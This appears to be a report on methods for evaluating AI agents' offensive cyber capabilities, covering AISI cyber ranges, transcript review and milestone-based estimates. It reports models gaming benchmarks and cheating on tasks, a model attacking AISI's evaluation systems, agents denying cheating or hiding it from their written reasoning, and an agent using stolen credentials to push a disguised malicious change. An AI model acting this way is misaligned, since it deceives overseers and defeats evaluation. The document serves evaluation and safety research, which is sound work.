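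Silent checkpoints can track a goal-only run by recording when the agent reaches each milestone without telling the agent. Shao and colleagues credit a checkpoint only when the required evidence appears in the transcript, for instance in a command's output, so trying the right action isn't enough. They call reaching the step of interest "exposure". Alongside the overall success rate, they report how many runs reached that step and how many of those succeeded. Runs that failed earlier still count as failures in the overall rate.

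In their main task, the agent had to find a generated value, carry out further actions, and then use the value to get the final result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low success rate, which suggested that it was poor at reusing the value, but the checkpoints showed that in many failed runs it had never seen the value. When it had seen the value, it usually finished the task.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether the model did worse because it confused two kinds of network service. Some services used HTTP, the protocol for websites, and one used SSH, which is for remote logins. In a study planned for 92 versions of the environment, one message explained which services used which protocol, and another of the same length contained no useful information. The model found the value in 95.4% of runs with the useful message and 65.5% with the other.

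The same message had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. Evaluators therefore can't assume a model will fail where its predecessor did. Runs with an added message can help explain a failure, but evaluators should keep them separate from the goal-only runs because the message is a hint.

In a probe, silent checkpoints also help to pick out successes by other routes. Suppose 100 attempts to steal the customer records give these results:

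| | Records copied out | Records not copied out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent logged in to the database server | 3 | 37 |
| Agent never logged in to it | 4 | 56 |

The overall success rate is 7%. Only the 40 runs in which the agent logged in show what it can do after logging in, and three of those succeeded. Evaluators who looked only at these runs would miss the four in which the agent got the records without logging in. Those four appear to be off-path successes, and their transcripts are the first to read.

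Evaluators should record when the agent passes each milestone, since a list of passed milestones doesn't show their order. They also need to keep the log where the agent can't access it, because the milestone names would reveal the expected route.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI scores its cyber ranges both by steps completed and by whether the agent finishes. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI's progress chart, which The Decoder reproduces, groups the steps under nine milestones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

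Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it. These are the main results for both ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones:

| Model | The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Not completed |
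| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | About 22 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's post later in May gives 3 in 10. With so few attempts, a difference of one success is weak evidence about the model's ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model, including GPT-5.5, had completed Cooling Tower at that point.

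The average number of steps can hide how the runs differed. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, but three of those runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only about two more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. An evaluator who saw only the two models' averages would not know that Mythos Preview had taken over the network in some runs and Opus 4.6 never had.

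The Cooling Tower results show why it matters where a run stops. When the earlier Mythos Preview failed, AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range. In Shao and colleagues' terms, the failed runs had little exposure to the skill the range was meant to test. A few weeks later, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

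AISI could not run every model equally often. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, but only five of up to 100 million. A model that succeeds in 20% of long runs on average still has a 33% chance of failing all five. The ranges were also easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

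A step count is a poor way to detect unexpected routes. Suppose an agent bypasses steps 10 to 20. If the graders credit the skipped steps, the run looks as if it followed the expected route, and if they don't, it looks less advanced than it is. Either way, someone has to compare the credited steps with the end state and the transcript to find out what happened.

### An unintended route in Zero Energy

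AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, without planting a route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company whose network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of Windows accounts. The network's protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches individual machines for attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

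The agents received only the objective. They started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section by recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of its main administrator account. A program can compare the recovered hash with the correct one, and an agent has no realistic chance of guessing it.

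This check is still narrower than the aim behind it. An agent might gain control of the research machines without recovering the hash, for example by creating its own administrator account, and a grader that checked only for the hash would record a failure. AISI lists the narrow goal among the test's limitations.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models solved the range in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

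AISI had no list of steps for the attack, but it expected the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines before reaching its internal systems. A fault in the range's router let them skip this stage by sending traffic from their starting machine that appeared to come from inside the network. That traffic could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that manage Windows accounts.

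How to count these successes depends on where the estimate assumes the attacker starts. They are relevant to an attacker already inside the network, because AISI describes the agents as having started from "a position of assumed compromise". For an outside attacker, they depend on a fault that AISI introduced by accident. Real networks have misconfigured routers too, but this test doesn't show how many have this particular fault. The agents still had to get from the internal services to the administrator's hash, and AISI says they did so by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools.

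Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying the models found attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and nobody was defending the network, so the success rates don't carry over directly to a real company. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Using both positions would let AISI measure the chance of getting in separately from the chance of taking control afterwards.

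## Reading transcripts to find out how the goal was reached

An end-state check records whether an agent met the goal condition, but not how. To find that out, evaluators have to read the transcript, which contains the agent's commands, their results and whatever reasoning the model wrote down.

This second judgement can reverse the ranking of two models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed successful runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks and the later Fable 5.1 passed 36. But Fable 5 exploited a weakness in the benchmark in 39 of its passes, often by copying the official solution from the project's version history. Fable 5.1 exploited a weakness in four of its passes. Without these passes, Fable 5 has 13 and Fable 5.1 has 32. The comparison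 is rough because the two models may not have had the same access to the version history.

Failed runs also need some reading, because an agent may have reached the goal in a way the check missed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Leaving these tasks out raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

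A pass in a probe doesn't show whether the agent found a valid alternative route or relied on a test artefact, which is why evaluators read the transcript. One objection is that this reading is unnecessary, because an agent that finds any unforeseen shortcut has shown a capability. That holds for valid alternative routes but not for test artefacts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over.

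### Reviewing a single run

The reviewer needs the expected route, a description of the real situation the estimate is about, and the full instructions the agent received. Kirgis and colleagues stress the instructions, which may be spread across the benchmark, the scaffolding and the model provider's prompt. Without the full instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether a departure from the expected route broke a rule. The review has four steps, which combine parts of several published methods.

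1. Mark the milestones. Note the message at which the agent reached each one, using the log of silent checkpoints if there is one, and note any that it skipped.
2. Find the first departure from the expected route. This is the first point at which the agent passes a milestone out of order or tries to reach the goal without going through the next milestone.
3. Name the step that produced success. Start from the moment the goal condition became true and work backwards, asking what each action depended on.
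4. Classify the run as expected route, valid alternative route or test artefact.

Take the theft of customer records again, with its four milestones: find the database server, steal an employee's password, log in, and copy the records out. An invented transcript of a successful run might look like this:

| Messages | What the agent did | Reviewer's note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–14 | Scanned the network and found the database server | First milestone reached |
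| 15–31 | Tried common passwords on employees' accounts, without success | Still on the expected route |
| 32–35 | Tried to connect to the machine that runs the end-state check, which refused the connection | First departure |
| 36–47 | Searched a shared drive and found a script containing a password for a reporting server | Password belongs to a program, not an employee |
| 48–60 | Logged in to the reporting server and found a copy of the customer records | Never logged in to the database server |
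| 61–66 | Copied the records to a machine outside the network | Goal condition met |

The first departure, at message 32, looks like an attempt to cheat, but it achieved nothing, and the run could have ended the same way without it. Tracing the run back from message 66 shows that it succeeded because the agent found the password in the script. The agent used that password to get into the reporting server, which let it copy the records.

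How the run is classified depends on where the script came from. If the designers wrote it as part of the simulated company, and real companies of this size leave passwords in similar scripts, the run is a valid alternative route. If the evaluators used the script to load invented records onto the server and forgot to delete it, the run is a test artefact, because no real company would have that file. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so the reviewer also has to check how the evaluators built the environment.

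### Showing that a shortcut earned the success

The failed connection at message 32 shows why suspicious behaviour isn't enough to call a success an artefact. Before attributing a score to a shortcut, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require evidence that the test made the shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. A hidden answer file doesn't explain the score if the agent reads it but submits its own work, and it doesn't inflate the score if the agent copies the answers but the grader rejects them.

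A score can also be wrong when the agent hasn't tried to game it. The grader for the WildClawBench benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. In such cases, Shao, Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent used the flaw, because the flaw alone produced the false success.

Some shortcuts look like ordinary good work. One speed benchmark ran a program once to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the program only had to look them up during the timed run. Storing results for reuse is a standard technique, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong unless they knew that both runs used the same inputs.

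Where they have a fair comparison, Shao, Chen and colleagues also measure how much the shortcut added:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

Here S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In five cases, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, and the empty submission had the highest value. The lowest value comes from Frontier Science, a set of research problems on which agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447. This value therefore seems to come from comparing two groups of existing runs, which may also have differed in other ways.

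### Using AI to review many transcripts

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long when a test produces hundreds of long runs, and spot checks can miss rare behaviour. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI built the AI-based tool that searched its logs. CAISI began with reviewer models deliberately set to flag too much, which might mean, for example, every internet search or every success that differed from the expected solution. People checked the flagged runs, and CAISI used their verdicts to narrow the criteria and stored them for testing later versions of the tool.

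The reviewer models worked better with more context. They had difficulty inferring from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the outcome. It also gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI has several models review the same transcript. Disagreements between the models helped CAISI find unclear rules, and combining their scores reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

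A probe can use most of this method, but it shouldn't narrow the criteria in the same way. CAISI is looking for cheating and suggests discarding runs that break the rules or marking them as failures. Evaluators running a probe are also looking for valid alternative routes. The broad first pass flags every success that differs from the expected solution, so it finds these routes, but a tool narrowed to detect only cheating would stop reporting them.

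Automated reviewers also make too many mistakes to decide alone whether a success is valid. Shao, Chen and colleagues tested their tool HackDetect on 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. Suppose a tool with the same error rates reviews 20 successes from a probe, 16 of them artefacts and four valid. On average it would accept 3.8 of the artefacts and 3.3 of the valid successes, so more than half of those it accepted would be false. People can read 20 transcripts in full and use the tool to search the failed runs.

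### AISI's study of attempted cheating

AISI used a language-model monitor for its July 2026 study of cheating on cyber tasks. Each task asked the agent to find a flag in a simulated environment and set limits on how it could do so. The monitor read the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and labelled both individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat. The Decoder gives these rates from AISI's charts:

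| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure is 67 out of 475 runs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if the runs were independent. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the way developers train a model has a large effect on how often it cheats.

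AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases it missed. Treating the rates as lower bounds is reasonable if the remaining false alarms don't outnumber the missed cases.

These rates count attempts, and an agent that searches for a published solution and finds nothing doesn't raise its score. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. A 14% rate of attempts is therefore compatible with no false successes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting a behaviour separately in successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions about scores. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it can't have inflated the success rate much.

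A failed attempt can still show some of what an agent can do. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. An end-state check would have recorded only that the model failed to find the flag.

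Reviewers can't rely on asking the agent what it did. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, and they may have misunderstood the rules.

The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is also weak evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, because it decides how much to write before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. When models did consider whether an action would be cheating, AISI saw them sometimes go ahead and sometimes hold back. Reasoning can point a reviewer to the right part of a transcript, but the classification should depend on the commands the agent ran and their effects.

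### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once reviewers have found the cheating runs, evaluators have to decide how to count them. METR (2026) had to do this when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

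| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. To see why, suppose an agent attempts a hard task 20 times, with two honest successes, eight successes by cheating and ten failures. Its success rate is 10% if the cheating runs count as failures, 17% if evaluators discard them and 50% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that none of the eight would have succeeded honestly. Discarding them assumes that they would have done so about as often as the other 12 runs, and counting them as successes assumes that all eight would have.

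METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

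For a probe, none of these three treatments is right for every run that METR would call cheating. METR's definition covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids, and a real attacker could use some of those forbidden strategies.

### Closing a route and running the agent again

Evaluators can remove a flaw in the environment and test the agent again, rather than guess what it would have done without the flaw. Luo and colleagues first make the smallest change that blocks the shortcut, then replay the recorded run in the repaired environment. Finally, they have agents attempt the task from scratch and review any new successes by the same standard as before.

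The replay tests for what Luo and colleagues call route closure, meaning that the recorded actions no longer get the protected information. It can't show what the agent would have tried next. Fresh runs test for empirical channel closure, meaning that no new attempt reached the information by any route. That result holds only for the agents and number of attempts the evaluators used, so another route may still exist.

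Luo and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, an agent had copied a bug fix from the project's version history. After the repair, the recorded command failed and fresh runs fixed the bug honestly. The second task was to produce a technical description of an industrial robot, and three models had each downloaded an existing one from a different place. The repair therefore cut off outside network access, since blocking a single address would not have stopped all three. Each model then made three fresh attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded.

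The third task shows why a replay isn't enough. The repair blocked the recorded command, so the replay failed as intended, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. After Luo and colleagues removed the copy, two models made another round of attempts. One attempt succeeded honestly, and none accessed the hidden test. But that round was small, and if each attempt still had a one-in-seven chance of finding another copy, eight independent attempts would all miss it 29% of the time.

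Suppose the script in the invented transcript turns out to be left over from building the test. When the evaluators delete it and replay the run, the login at message 48 fails. But in fresh runs, some agents find the same password in a log file that the script had written. The evaluators delete the log too and start 100 more runs, in which three agents copy the records by routes that would exist in a real company. The success rate without the leftover password is about 3%, and the evaluators don't have to decide whether to discard the earlier runs or count them as failures.

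### Errors by reviewers

Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. They found the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

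A second analyst made the problem worse by saying the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that either analyst was misleading them on purpose, but they could not rule it out. They also found simpler mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

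In a probe, a reviewer that adopts the agent's point of view might accept an artefact as a valid route because the agent described it as one. Giving the reviewer the intended solution, as CAISI does, could cause the opposite error if the reviewer treats every departure from that solution as cheating. Wrongly rejecting a valid route is the more dangerous error for an inability argument because it makes the system look less capable than it is.

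A transcript may not accurately show what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agent disguised commands it ran through tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. A separate command log, stored where the agent can't change it, would help reviewers detect disguised commands.

Double review, in which two reviewers classify the same runs separately, measures how consistently people apply the categories. Two of Luo's team did this for 39 successful runs and agreed on 34, or 87%, about whether the success was legitimate. That sounds high, but two reviewers who put nearly every run in the same category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

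κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 83%, so κ is only 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The same reviewer was harsher in all five disagreements. The published figures fit only one breakdown, in which both reviewers rejected 33 of the runs and both accepted one. Luo's automated judges matched the reviewers on all 31 runs where the two people agreed on a more detailed label, but only one of those runs was a legitimate success. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how well people or models recognise a valid success, the judgement a probe depends on most.

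Reviewers who agree can both be wrong. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and two people may share a wrong idea of what a real company's network contains. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's verdict. In Luo's system, the second judge sees the first judge's verdict and reasons when checking a rejected success, but doesn't see the verdict when checking an accepted one.

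Evaluators can also report reviewers' disagreements in the result. Suppose 200 goal-only runs produce eight off-path successes, and two reviewers agree that five are valid and one is an artefact but disagree about the other two. The evaluators can report that 2.5% to 3.5% of runs reached the goal by a valid alternative route, depending on whether the two disputed runs count, and describe those runs so that readers can judge.

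## Comparing goal-only results with the chained estimate

Once reviewers have separated the valid successes from the test artefacts, evaluators can compare the probe's success rate with the chained estimate. Højmark and colleagues ran the closest published comparison in 2024. The models are now old and the full runs weren't quite goal-only, but the experiment is still the best evidence of how far apart the two numbers can be.

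### Ten tasks, graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues gave agents ten tasks that involved using a terminal, running Python code, and solving logic and maths problems. They adapted several from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. In one task, the agent had to calculate how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. In another, it followed a trail of puzzles through a series of text files. In nearly every task, each step depended on the result of the previous one, which favours the milestone method. GPT-3.5 did four of the tasks and GPT-4o did six.

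Each task had 100 full runs of up to 30 messages and 100 trials of each milestone. Each full run was graded in two ways. In-order grading counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the listed order, as well as the correct final answer. Outcome grading required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Chained estimate | Upper limit of its 97.5% interval | In-order success rate | Outcome success rate |
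| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
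| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

With in-order grading, the full-run rate fell inside the chained estimate's interval on every task except agent script. With outcome grading, it was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. The chained estimates were therefore good predictions of how often the agent completed the expected route, but often too low for how often it got the right answer.

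The count of seven out of ten slightly overstates the disagreement, because the intervals account for chance in the milestone trials but not in the full runs. On Collatz sequence, 76 of 100 full runs succeeded, and the interval's upper limit was 75.3%. If the true rate were exactly 75.3%, 76 or more successes would occur almost half the time. The same calculation gives a probability of more than a third for marathon pace and about 6% for Secret Santa. For the other four tasks (agent script, scavenger hunt, food sales and freon volume), the probability is less than 1%, so chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

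More milestones didn't mean a bigger error. The simple baseline task "double then double" had eight milestones and almost no gap, while "freon volume" had only two and a gap of 35 percentage points.

### Splitting the gap in two

The gap between the outcome rate and the chained estimate can come from other routes, or from the way the evaluators measured the expected one. The in-order rate separates these:

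outcome rate − chained estimate = (outcome rate − in-order rate) + (in-order rate − chained estimate)

On scavenger hunt, the gap is 39.8 percentage points. Runs that ended with the right answer but failed in-order grading account for 33 points. The other 6.8 are the difference between measuring the expected route from full runs and from milestone trials.

| Task | Outcome minus chained (percentage points) | Outcome minus in-order | In-order minus chained |
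| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent script | 2.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Debugging program | 3.6 | 10 | −6.4 |
| Secret Santa | 16.3 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.8 | 33 | 6.8 |
| Food sales | 18.1 | 22 | −3.9 |
| Freon volume | 35.4 | 33 | 2.4 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 13.8 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

Outcome minus in-order probably overstates off-path success because it also includes runs in which the grader missed a milestone. Højmark and colleagues don't give a count of these runs for each task, so some of the 33 scavenger hunt runs may not be off-path successes.

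The difference between the in-order result and the chained estimate reflects both unrepresentative prepared states and chance, since the two come from separate sets of runs. None of the ten differences is much larger than one standard error, so chance alone could explain all of them. Most of the average gap between the goal-only result and the chained estimate comes from runs that failed in-order grading but still got the right answer.

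The experiment provides much less evidence about rare successes, which are the reason for chaining. Agent script was the only task with an outcome rate below 25%. Its in-order rate was ten times the chained estimate, and its outcome rate was three times the in-order rate, or 30 times the chained estimate. But the in-order rate comes from one success and the outcome rate from three, so both ratios could easily be very different in a larger sample.

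The full runs also used the same prompt as the milestone trials, including instructions to submit each milestone. Agents therefore knew the expected route, which could have helped them reach the answer or discouraged them from trying another way. It isn't clear which effect was larger. Evaluators could find out by comparing full runs that include the milestone instructions with full runs that give only the goal, grading both by outcome.

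### When one success contradicts the estimate

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the chained estimate may be so low that evaluators expect no successes in the probe. Suppose the estimate comes with an upper bound U. If the true success rate is no higher than U, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is at most

1 − (1 − U)ⁿ

Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation provides a real value for U. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Phuong's team reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a single full attempt succeeds. With U = 1/2,700, the chance of any success in 20 goal-only runs is at most about 0.7%, so one confirmed success would be strong evidence against the estimate.

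A single success is less surprising in a larger probe:

| Goal-only runs | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1/2,700 | Chance of at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 5.4% |

The same applies when evaluators test many tasks. If they make 20 runs on each of 50 tasks, and every task has a true success rate of 1/2,700, they have a 31% chance of seeing at least one success across the 1,000 runs.

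The probability that the bound is correct after a success depends not only on the 0.7% but also on how plausible an unlisted route was before the probe. Suppose the evaluators thought there was a 5% chance that the agent had an unlisted route that works in one run out of 20, and a 95% chance that the bound was correct. If the route exists, 20 runs have a 64% chance of at least one success. A confirmed success should then raise their 5% to at least 82%.

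The bound can also be too low because of bad luck in the milestone trials. Phuong's team used the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian interval. If such bounds were too low 2.5% of the time even when the milestone method's assumptions held, chance would produce a conflict in up to about 3% of 20-run probes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a Bayesian interval doesn't guarantee that error rate, so 3% is only a rough estimate.

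Evaluators have to classify a success as real or as an artefact before using it in this test, because artefacts can be far more common than real successes. At the 1% rate that CAISI found for o4-mini, 20 runs have an 18% chance of producing at least one artefact, about 25 times the chance of a real success under the bound. An unclassified success is therefore weak evidence against the estimate. Reviewers would ideally classify it without knowing the bound, so that they aren't tempted to explain away an inconvenient result.

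### A success rate above the estimate

If the valid success rate is clearly higher than the chained estimate, the next step is to use the silent checkpoints to count how many successes followed the expected route.

If successes by the expected route occur about as often as the chained estimate implies, and the other successes came by valid alternative routes, the milestone measurements may be accurate but the list of milestones incomplete. The evaluators can then keep the chained estimate for the expected route and add the measured rate for the alternatives. Suppose the chained estimate is 1/400, or 0.25%, and 200 goal-only runs include six successes by valid alternative routes. The combined estimate is 0.25% + 3% = 3.25%. Almost all the uncertainty is in the alternative-route rate, because six successes in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 6%.

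Adding the two rates keeps some of the precision of chaining, but the total can still miss a route that no run took. Writing new milestones for the routes the probe found would make the rates for those routes more precise, but it wouldn't help with routes the probe missed.

If more runs succeed by the expected route than the chained estimate predicts, the agent is completing the steps more often than it did in the milestone tests, perhaps because the prepared states were worse than the ones it reaches by itself. This violates the transport assumption, and adding routes to the milestone list won't fix that.

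### A success rate close to the estimate

The chained estimate can closely match the outcome rate when two errors cancel out. On Debugging program, the chained estimate was 36.4% and the outcome rate was 40%. Of the 100 runs, 30 passed in-order grading, and another ten got the right answer without passing it. The chained estimate was too high for the expected route in that sample and left out the other ten successes.

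This matters if the evaluators want to use the same milestones for the next model. A newer model might find alternative routes much more often without completing the expected one any more often, and the totals would then no longer agree. Evaluators should therefore read the successful transcripts even when the totals do agree.

Small probes also make agreement look stronger than it is. If the chained estimate is 10% and two of 20 goal-only runs succeed, the rates are identical. But two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, so the chained estimate could still be too low by a factor of three.

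### A success rate below the estimate

A goal-only success rate below the chained estimate may be due to chance. If the chained estimate is 20% and two of 20 goal-only runs succeed, the observed rate is half the estimate, but a true rate of 20% would produce two or fewer successes about one time in five.

If the difference persists over more runs, the milestone tests were probably easier than the same steps in a full run. A prepared starting state lacks the failed commands, half-finished files and mistaken conclusions that an agent accumulates in a full run, and it can also hint at what to do next. In the customer-records example, an agent that starts with an employee's password already knows that it needs a password and that this one works. An agent starting from scratch may never look for a password, or may find one and not realise that it is useful.

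Small advantages from starting each milestone in a prepared state multiply across milestones. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 50% of the time from prepared states, but only 40% of the time from the states it reaches by itself. The chained estimate is 6.25% and the true rate for the expected route is 2.56%, so the estimate is about 2.4 times the true rate.

Agent script shows how much the starting state can affect the chained estimate. GPT-3.5 passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 trials, and all seven solutions appeared to be poor. When the second milestone started from these solutions, the chained estimate was 0.1%. When Højmark and colleagues reran it from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, compared with the 1% they had measured in full runs with in-order grading. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 passed the second milestone about 1% of the time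 from its own solutions and about 60% of the time from the human-written one.

Højmark and colleagues treat the 1% as the true rate, but it comes from only one success in 100 runs. A true rate of 4.3% would produce one success or none about 7% of the time, and a true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success about 10% of the time. The full runs therefore can't rule out either estimate with much confidence. The rerun does show that changing the starting state moved the estimate by a factor of 43.

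It also shows why the original interval was too narrow. The upper limit of 0.3% was calculated as if the 100 trials of the second milestone were independent, but they all started from the same seven solutions. If those seven happened to be unusually bad, repeating the second milestone from them thousands of times wouldn't have revealed it.

In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that human-written states could bias results in either direction. When the agent rarely passes the earlier milestones, evaluators could calculate the estimate from each kind of starting state and report the range. For agent script, that range would have been 0.1% to 4.3%, which would at least have shown how little the milestone tests had established.

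### Step-by-step rates from complete runs

Evaluators can avoid prepared states by recording each step during complete runs. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does this with 41 known bugs in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent gets a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build a working attack. An automatic grader checks for up to 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers that range from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code.

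Nine models each made three attempts per bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got furthest:

| Tier | Bugs on which Mythos Preview reached it in at least one attempt | Share of the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the faulty code | 41 of 41 | – |
| Trigger the bug | 37 | 90% |
| Control some memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 95% |
| Gain access outside the sandbox | 21 | 60% |
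| Take control of the program | 18 | 86% |

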